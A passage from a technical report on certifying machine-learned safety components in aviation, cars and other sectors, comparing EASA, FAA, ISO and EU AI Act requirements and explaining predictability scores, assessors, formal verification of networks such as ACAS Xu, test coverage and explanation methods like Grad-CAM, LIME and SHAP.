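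Four of these nine objectives have more to do with predictability. In them, EASA asks for an indication of confidence in each output, and for monitors that check whether inputs are inside the ODD and whether outputs and confidence are within set limits. A component could meet all four even if no one could explain any of its outputs. EASA also wants recordings from which investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and wants them stored on a crashworthy medium if the system is on board.

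Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations that are clear, relevant to the task and short enough for the time available. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, EASA would want the crew to know beforehand, because lowering it affects the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, an explanation may be useless until the emergency is over. EASA also counts what pilots learned about the system in training as part of the explanation, because they use it to work out for themselves why the system is behaving as it is.

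One EASA objective is for the applicant to ensure that explanations for users are valid. This is the closest EASA comes to requiring faithfulness. The objective is one sentence long, and EASA suggests no ways to comply with it, although it does for the objectives on clarity, relevance and timing. Applicants therefore have little guidance on how to show that an explanation is true.

How much explanation users need depends on the system's authority. EASA distinguishes assistance to a person (Level 1), teamwork in which the system can act under a person's full oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation (Level 3). A display that points out nearby aircraft belongs to Level 1A and needs no special explanations, because pilots work much as they did before. Explanations become necessary at Level 1B, which includes systems that recommend a diversion airport. At Level 3B, the system is fully autonomous,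 so there is no user who needs an explanation. Developers and investigators need explanations of their own at every level.

EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to fully meet its explainability and learning-assurance objectives. If they meet these objectives only partly, it lets them compensate with other protection, such as a runtime monitor and a conventional backup. They cannot use such protection to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

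### Limits on criticality and on learning in service

EASA will initially accept components trained on labelled data only up to level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. This excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Equivalent limits apply in air traffic management. For now, EASA also does not allow the assurance level to be reduced for items inside an AI/ML constituent. Car makers have more freedom because they can use two independent ASIL B components for an ASIL D function.

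EASA also requires the model to be frozen when it is approved. Developers may retrain it later, but Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as expecting them to do so offline and to introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. This rule favours predictability over adaptability. A model that kept learning could adjust to a new airport or a worn camera, but the evidence gathered before its approval would gradually stop applying to it.

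### EASA's move from guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA told Halldale that the proposal deliberately limits criticality at first and does not permit continuous learning in safety-related systems.

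The specifications are not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields. EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences and aerodromes among those affected.

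The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would require every safety-critical AI component to be explainable, whatever other safeguards were in place. Its stated reasons are that people must be able to scrutinise a system, investigate its failures and improve it. Good recordings would serve some of these purposes even for an opaque network.

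In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, says the draft uses the ODD as a substitute for traceability, so that developers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred under conditions the system was built for. The post also says that a component that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

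For Level 3, the post describes oversight either by a remote person who intervenes when alerted or by an independent system that does the job of a watchful human. If an independent system is used, engineers would also have to anticipate that system's failures.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called the third issue a proposal. The paper also covers AI tools that engineers use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on it without such checks, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

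### The US approach and the joint aviation standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no comparable list of AI objectives. It considers learned components project by project under its existing rules, and it too can issue special conditions for novel features. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles rather than requirements. The roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses and learning from experience, and it distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Applicants can propose evidence that suits their product, but they have less guidance when choosing a component, because they may not know what the FAA will accept until well into a project.

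A joint industry standard could give both authorities a common basis. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. It is meant to define a development process for learned components, much as DO-178C does for conventional software, starting with models trained offline on labelled data. In 2024, EASA described the standard as still under development. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 slide deck by Waller, lists the joint working group among the agency's collaborators. Even after publication, each authority must recognise the standard before it can serve as a route to approval.

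### Cars, machines and nuclear plant

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a voluntary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends two existing car standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a fault-free system can't handle the situation, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements, then address data, testing and monitoring in use, and finally present an assurance argument. They determine which properties matter for the function in question, so explainability can support the argument without being required of every component.

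In general industry, IEC 61508 gives little guidance on AI beyond its entry listing AI as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4, which may cover only AI that corrects faults. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI components into classes by how far existing safety standards can apply to them, but it contains no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025, with planned parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. In September 2025, ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC (2025) TS 6254, a specification on the aims and methods of explainability in all sectors. Documents of this kind are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an authority refers to them.

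The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, by contrast, is law, and applies from 20 January 2027. An independent body will have to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This phrase fits components that keep learning better than those frozen before sale, so its application to frozen networks is open to dispute. Machines designed to work with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and space of movement. Where relevant, they must also tell operators, in terms they can understand, what they are going to do and why. This is an unusually direct legal requirement for explanation, though a message as brief as "stopping, person in the way" might satisfy it. Makers must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year.

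Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation mostly sets goals and leaves the choice of techniques to the plant's operator, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. For computer-based safety systems, it looks for excellent development and independent checks of the finished product. In 2024, it and its US and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which relates the scrutiny needed to the consequences of an AI failure and the system's autonomy. An older nuclear standard, IEC 61513, suggests claiming no better than about 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for a single system containing software, even software of the highest quality. A claim of higher reliability would be hard to justify for a learned component.

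### Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. Its approach comes largely from guidelines by an expert group that advised the European Commission. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains that the group listed transparency and technical robustness separately among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

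Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, the "deployer", to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a pedestrian detector, this could mean stating how much worse it performs in fog. The instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Much of what Article 13 requires for transparency would also help a deployer predict failures.

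Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Systems should be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also address the risk that the system's biased outputs become its training data. EASA, by contrast, does not accept learning in service.

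Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in them. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. It exists mainly to let people challenge decisions about themselves, and has little to do with whether an engineer can approve a component.

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started yet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the final amendment had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, including safety components in road traffic management and in water, gas and electricity supply. The later date applies to AI in products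 already covered by EU safety laws. Articles 13 and 15 do not directly bind makers of aircraft, cars and trains, but the EU must take the articles' requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector, as EASA is doing with NPA 2025-07.

### How the demands compare

| Text | Status | On predictability | On explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Guidance; EASA can impose such guidance by special condition | Coverage of the ODD, generalisation bounds, stability, monitoring | Objectives for engineers and investigators, and for users from Level 1B |
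| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Representative data, robustness, monitoring in service | Users must understand the system's limitations |
| FAA roadmap | Guidance | Evidence agreed for each project | No separate set of objectives |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Requirements derived from the vehicle's safety requirements | Possible support for the assurance argument |
| Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from January 2027 | Operation within a defined task and space | What the machine will do and why, where relevant |
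| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Declared accuracy and the circumstances that affect it | Output that deployers can interpret |

The Machinery Regulation and Article 13 require explanation or interpretability as such, but mainly for the people who use the system. Neither requires makers to explain a network's internal workings. EASA's objectives go further by also covering explanations for engineers and investigators, but they allow other safeguards to compensate for part of any missing explainability. For cars, nuclear plants and US aircraft, explanations are one kind of evidence among several. None of these texts therefore automatically excludes an opaque network, although EASA's limits on criticality keep it out of the functions where a failure would do the most harm.

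The AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and EASA's 2024 paper set no numerical threshold for predictability or explainability. Under NPA 2025-07, organisations would define their own measurable performance indicators. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises AI regulation for this lack of verifiable limits, and argues that DO-178 proves such limits are possible for very complex systems. That argument overstates what aviation has achieved, because aviation's numerical targets apply to whole functions but not to the software within them.

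An engineer can use the failure rate allowed by the function's integrity level to calculate how often the learned component may fail dangerously. The engineer can't do a similar calculation for explainability, because none of these texts states how often an explanation may be wrong or how much of it a pilot has to understand.

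## How can a component's predictability be measured or proved?

Regulators' texts give no scale for predictability, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes measuring it by the error of the best forecast that anyone could make for a system. The paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time but differ in how much a forecaster needs to know. For two of them, a simple curve based on either bends or fog is enough. Two more require both, and no simple formula based on bends and fog works well for the last two.

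### Scoring the best forecast

Suppose a component receives an input x, and the result v is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecaster, which may be a person or a program, states a probability of success q(x) beforehand. The Brier score penalises this forecast by (q(x) − v)², so a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the component succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The component's unpredictability is then

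Q = min_{q ∈ F_b} E[(q(x) − v)²],

where E is the average over the inputs that the component meets in use, and F_b contains every forecasting method that costs no more than a budget b in data, computing power or time. In words, unpredictability is the lowest expected error that any forecaster of limited cost can achieve. A more general version also takes account of the user, earlier events and how far ahead the forecast looks.

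The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true probability of success is p, the expected score of a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p, but p(1 − p) remains however good the forecaster is. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.21. For any of the six driving systems, a forecaster who knows only the success rate scores 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, assuming each journey either succeeds or fails. A forecaster who also knows about bends and fog can improve on that score for four of the systems.

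The budget matters because a system that looks erratic to a forecaster with a small budget may be predictable to a better one. A fully deterministic system would have an unpredictability of zero if the forecaster's budget were unlimited, though finding the perfect forecaster could be impractical. Engineers can only report the score of the best forecaster they have found, so a published figure is more like an upper limit on unpredictability. The figure means little without a description of the information the forecaster had.

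A component that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, just like one that always succeeds, because a constant forecast is right every time. For this reason, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends plotting predictability against performance and dropping any candidate that another beats on both. This often leaves several candidates. In the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest in which simulated agents search for rewards, an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. Choosing between them requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for the extra predictability.

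Making a component simpler does not necessarily make its errors easier to predict. A detector that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is easy to explain, and its output is easy to predict, but predicting when it will be wrong requires finding the pedestrians, which was the original task.

### Two detectors and the validity envelope

Suppose two detectors are each right 90% of the time, and the weather is clear in 80% of cases and foggy in the rest.

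| | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog-sensitive detector | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Uniform detector | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The best forecast for the fog-sensitive detector is 1 in clear weather, with a penalty of 0, and 0.5 in fog, with a penalty of 0.25. Fog is present a fifth of the time, so the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The best forecast for the uniform detector is always 0.9, with an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If engineers use the fog-sensitive detector only in clear weather, it is always right but unavailable a fifth of the time. If they restrict the uniform detector in the same way, it is unavailable just as often and still right only 90% of the time when in use.

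The conditions worth keeping form the component's validity envelope, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines as the largest part of its working conditions in which its expected performance is at least ω and the expected error of the forecasts is at most σ. With ω = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, clear weather qualifies for the fog-sensitive detector, but no set of weather conditions qualifies for the uniform one.

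This definition has a weakness for safety work because both limits apply to averages. Taken literally, it would also include about 8% of the foggy cases in the fog-sensitive detector's envelope. The average success rate would still be 99%, even though the detector fails half the time in those cases. An engineer should therefore apply the performance limit to each condition separately.

The envelope also depends on how reliably the system recognises the conditions. If a fog sensor misclassifies 5% of the foggy cases as clear, the fog-sensitive detector will run in 81% of all cases and fail in about 0.6% of those, which is much lower than 10% but no longer zero.

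Brier scores are hard to interpret at low failure rates. A component that fails once in 10,000 cases scores about 0.0001 with a constant forecast, whether or not its failures follow a pattern. Weather forecasters deal with a similar problem by comparing a forecast's score with that of a constant forecast. Here, knowing the weather lowers the score by 44% for the fog-sensitive detector and not at all for the uniform one.

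### Forecasts by people and by assessors

Drivers and operators already forecast how a machine will perform when they decide when to trust it, but people have not forecast language models well. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) cites a test in which people were barely better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed. It also cites evidence that people's forecasts become less reliable as models become more capable.

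A component can also estimate its own chance of success. This is convenient, but it requires running the component first, and the estimate draws only on what the component has learned. Training one network both to do a task and to estimate its own chance of success may also make it worse at the task.

An assessor, a separate model that predicts where the component will succeed, avoids some of these problems. To build one, engineers run the component on test inputs that were not in its training data and record where it succeeds. They describe each input by features, such as distance and lighting, and train the assessor to predict success from those features. Then they check its predictions on further inputs. An assessor that uses only the input can give a warning before the component runs. Using the component's output as well usually makes success easier to predict, but it delays the warning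 until the component has run.

In the AnimalAI contest, always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. An assessor that also knew the features of each task scored 0.148. When the only task features it knew were the reward's size, distance and vertical position, it scored 0.154. In another experiment, researchers used an assessor to decide which data-formatting tasks to give to versions of GPT-3. By rejecting tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly more accurately than the assessor did, but obtaining it meant running GPT-3 on every task.

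### The "General scales" study

Assessors often do badly on tasks unlike those they learned from. In the 2025 preprint of the *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by describing tasks in general terms. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, covering fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as length that make a question harder without requiring more ability. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. It scored each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale and added a nineteenth rating for how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

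Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and trained a separate assessor for each model, using only the 19 ratings. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the forecast and actual success rates.

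| What the assessor was tested on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks absent from its training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks absent from its training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. Another assessor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched the AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on an ordinary processor for the assessor that used ratings.

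OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate language model, but it was less predictable than GPT-4o. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.85, while GPT-4o answered 71% correctly, with an AUROC of 0.88. On new benchmarks, the forecasts got worse mainly for models trained to reason step by step.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, puts the accuracy of the forecasts at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. Always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been right 71% of the time in the preprint's tests, so the forecasts are a clear improvement, though less impressive than the 88% figure suggests. The ratings also indicate why a model is likely to fail.

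The study tested only language models, so it is at most indirect evidence about braking systems or collision warnings. Microsoft expects the method to extend to models that handle images and to robots. For a pedestrian detector, engineers could replace the language scales with ratings for distance, contrast and how much of the person is hidden. A bigger obstacle is that a reliable detector would produce few failures to learn from. Even o1 failed on about 2,500 of the questions, whereas a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 would provide only about ten failures in 100,000 tests.

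### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 90% chance of success, about 90% succeed. To measure this, engineers sort forecasts into bands, compare the average forecast in each band with the share of successes, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. A constant forecast of 90% is perfectly calibrated for the fog-sensitive detector, but it doesn't show when fog makes the detector less reliable. If fog becomes twice as common, the constant forecast will also be wrong, because the detector will be right only 80% of the time. Separate forecasts for clear weather and fog will remain correct.

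The confidence figures that networks produce often need correcting. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that many image classifiers of the time were overconfident. Dividing a network's scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities corrected most of this overconfidence. The division leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the predicted label stays the same. But engineers fit the constant to particular data, and it may be wrong once conditions change. Further training can also undo good calibration, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4 on human preferences.

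Confirming that forecasts of 99.99% deserve the figure takes as much failure-free testing as showing an equally low failure rate.

### Capability and guessing in language models

Two leading language models tested in late 2026 had nearly equal overall capability but differed widely in how foreseeably they failed. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, asks models factual questions that they may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of declining. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models scored 58 and 59 on the firm's index of overall capability.

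If each model had known the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, then at their hallucination rates Opus 5.5 would have given 250 wrong answers and Carbon 55. About 67% of Opus 5.5's answers would then be right, against 90% of Carbon's. The index reflects some of this difference, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding hallucination 5% of the total weight. If the firm scores this as 100 minus the hallucination rate, Carbon gains about two points over Opus 5.5 from it, which is more than Carbon's whole lead.

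Google's less capable Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50 on the index, guessed less often than Gemini 4 Carbon. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports guessing rates of 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon. These rates cover only one part of predictability, because they measure how often a model guesses when it lacks a fact but don't show whether anyone could have foreseen which questions it would get wrong.

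### Warning of unfamiliar inputs

Because a network can assign high confidence to meaningless images, engineers often add a separate check for inputs unlike the training data. One common method compares the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit. A lower limit flags more unfamiliar images but also more ordinary ones.

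False alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a check catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2% of the alarms will be genuine. With a camera that takes ten images a second, the check would raise an alarm about every two seconds. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged images in a row, but that delays the response.

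Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of failure, because the detector may recognise a new model of bus and miss a pedestrian in an ordinary street. An assessor trained on the detector's actual mistakes can help predict that kind of miss, but its predictions are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so a careful design may need both an assessor and a check for unfamiliar inputs.

### What a verifier proves about a network

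Forecasts and tests rely on samples of a component's behaviour. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tested. Engineers specify a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the component's output f_θ(x) is in Y for every x in X.

Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. A tiny example network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units that compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5). The network's output is a − b. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

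A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Here a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.5, so a − b could be as high as 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that a and b depend on the same x. The verifier then splits the inputs into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, b is off and the output is x, which is at most 0.5. If x is above 0.5, both units are on and the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

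In a large network, thousands of units may be on for some inputs in X and off for others, and each may require another split. Verifiers use quick bounds to rule out as many cases as possible and split only where necessary. They end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if they run out of time. A counterexample gives developers a specific failure to examine.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

The best-known example of such proofs concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports no conflict. Its designers calculated the right advice for many situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory on board, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 of the on-or-off units and five inputs, which are the distance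 between the two aircraft, their two speeds and two angles.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. They proved this property for all 42 networks on which they tested it. They proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. Some other checks produced counterexamples. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

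*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined proofs about similar networks with a model of how two aircraft move, because a rule about one piece of advice doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart for a whole encounter. It proved some systems safe for every encounter that the model allowed. Potentially unsafe encounters appeared when the model let the aircraft manoeuvre more freely, so the guarantee depends on how well the model describes real flying.

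ACAS Xu suited this approach unusually well because it has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and the original table specifies the right answer.

### Network sizes and properties within reach

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. The leading programs in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition now settle most of the ACAS Xu problems within a couple of minutes. The 2025 contest also included image classifiers with a few million parameters, and its extended set of problems included VGG-16, a 2014 image network with 138 million parameters.

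These figures can mislead about what is practical, because the difficulty of a proof depends as much on the set of inputs as on the size of the network. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel of a given photograph to change. Most units then stay on or stay off whatever value the pixel takes, so the verifier has few cases to split. Proving something about all photographs of a street would be far harder, even for a much smaller network. As of 2026, exact methods still generally struggle with deep networks, as *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* notes. Small networks that process a few sensor readings are the most promising candidates for useful proofs.

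### Writing the property for a camera

Even an unlimited verifier would need a property to prove. An engineer can describe "an aircraft ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but the only specification for a pedestrian detector is a set of labelled images. A formal specification would need a formula that picks out every image with a pedestrian, and that formula could itself be used as the detector.

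Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. For a given photograph x, they prove that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than ε. If ε is one brightness level out of 255, the proof covers an enormous number of slightly altered images. It does not cover the same scene with the pedestrian a step to the left, or the same street in fog, because either would change many pixels by more than ε. The proof also doesn't establish that the original label was right. If the detector misses the pedestrian in x, the verifier may prove that the detector misses the pedestrian in every nearby image too.

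One can get closer to real conditions by describing changes to an image with a few parameters, such as brightness or angle of rotation, and proving the property over their ranges. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues went further in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to generate a plausible image from the aircraft's position and heading, and joined the two networks. The combined network had only a few inputs, so they could prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to real images with a wet surface or a shadow that the generator never learned.

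### Covering the operational design domain

When proof is impractical, engineers can at least check that their tests reach every part of the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces* demonstrates this on VerticalCAS, a related collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The paper divides relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. With nine options for the previous advice, this makes 55,296,000 combinations.

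Most of the reduction comes from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice, which narrows what the tests cover and leaves 192,000 combinations. Physical limits then reduce these to 76,416. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute cannot close a gap of 1,500 feet in ten seconds, so tests can leave out that combination. The method also leaves out encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This is more debatable, because wrong advice, which the tests are supposed to find, could make such an encounter dangerous.

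The researchers already had 1.97 million records from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. They had not designed the simulations for coverage, so the figure is not a fair measure of VerticalCAS, but it shows that a large number of tests can still miss most combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

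A combination counts as covered after a single test, whatever the result. Full coverage would therefore show that engineers had tested every combination, but not that the component works everywhere. For a small network with few inputs, a verifier could check every point in each combination instead of just one.

### Does the installed model match the trained one?

Developers train and test a model on powerful computers, then convert it to run on the processor in the aircraft. The converted copy may store numbers with fewer digits, add them in a different order or approximate some functions differently. Evidence about the trained model applies to the converted copy only if these changes do not significantly affect its outputs.

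Ideally, the installed copy of a trained model would give results identical to the original's down to the last digit, but this is hard to achieve. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose allowing the copy to differ from the model within a margin. If the trained model is never wrong by more than e₁ on the test data, and the copy never differs from it by more than e₂, the copy is never wrong by more than e₁ + e₂ on those data. Engineers can therefore set the margin by subtracting e₁ from the permitted error. Valot and colleagues derive similar margins for other measures, such as average error. For classifiers, they find the margin by experiment, since a tiny difference can change the label when two scores are almost equal.

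They tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 test samples. The strictest requirement allowed the copy to differ by up to 0.008, in the network's own units.

| How the copy stores numbers | Largest difference | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, standard format (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
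| 16-bit floating point, less precise format (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |

The two 16-bit formats use the same amount of memory, but BF16 uses more of it to represent very large and very small numbers and less for precision. For the conversion, the team had to rebuild the network by hand because it contained a type of operation that none of the automatic code generators they considered could handle.

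Valot and colleagues checked the differences only on test samples and left a proof for all inputs to future work. Such differences can also undermine a formal proof, because many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact while processors round them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found altered images that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had certified the network as robust to such alterations. A proof meant to support certification therefore has to allow for the rounding on the processor that will run the network.

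## What can explanation methods tell an engineer about a candidate component?

Tests and proofs can show where a component succeeds, but they don't show which features of the input its success depends on. A pedestrian detector may score well because it has learned the shape of a person, or because most of the pedestrians in its data were on zebra crossings. If two candidates have similar scores, an engineer would prefer the one that relies on shape, since the one that relies on crossings will probably do worse on roads without them. Post-hoc explanation methods can help find such weaknesses. They are much less useful for showing that a component has none, because an explanation can be unfaithful, and even a faithful one usually covers only a single output.

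### Heat maps over images

A heat map marks each part of an image according to how much it influenced the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how much the score S for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients are often noisy. They can also be close to zero for a pixel that matters, if the score has already levelled off. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real image x:

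(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. The late layers of an image network produce grids of numbers, A^k, that show where in the image the network responded to various patterns. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight α_k, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, max(0, Σ α_k A^k). In many current networks the grid has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, an area that could contain a whole distant pedestrian.

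Occlusion slides a grey patch across the image and records how much the network's score drops at each position, so it requires no access to the network's internals.

Engineers can use heat maps to look for spurious cues. If the map for "bear" highlights the snow, the network may have learned to recognise snow. But a map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may have responded to their shape, the colour of the trousers or the stripes of the crossing behind them.

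### Local surrogates and Shapley values

LIME explains one output by fitting a simple model around it. It makes many altered copies x′ of the input, runs the component f on all of them, and fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising

Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

The weight π(x′) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The weights in g serve as the explanation. A related method, anchors, produces a rule instead, such as "speed above 50 km/h and distance below 20 metres". Each rule comes with a precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same output.

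Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP applies them to the features of an input. With d features, the value for feature j is

Φ_j = Σ_J [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J)],

where the sum covers every set J of features that doesn't include j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The term v(J) is the component's average output when the features in J keep their actual values and the others take values from reference data. In other words, Φ_j is the average change from adding feature j, taken over every order in which one could add the features.

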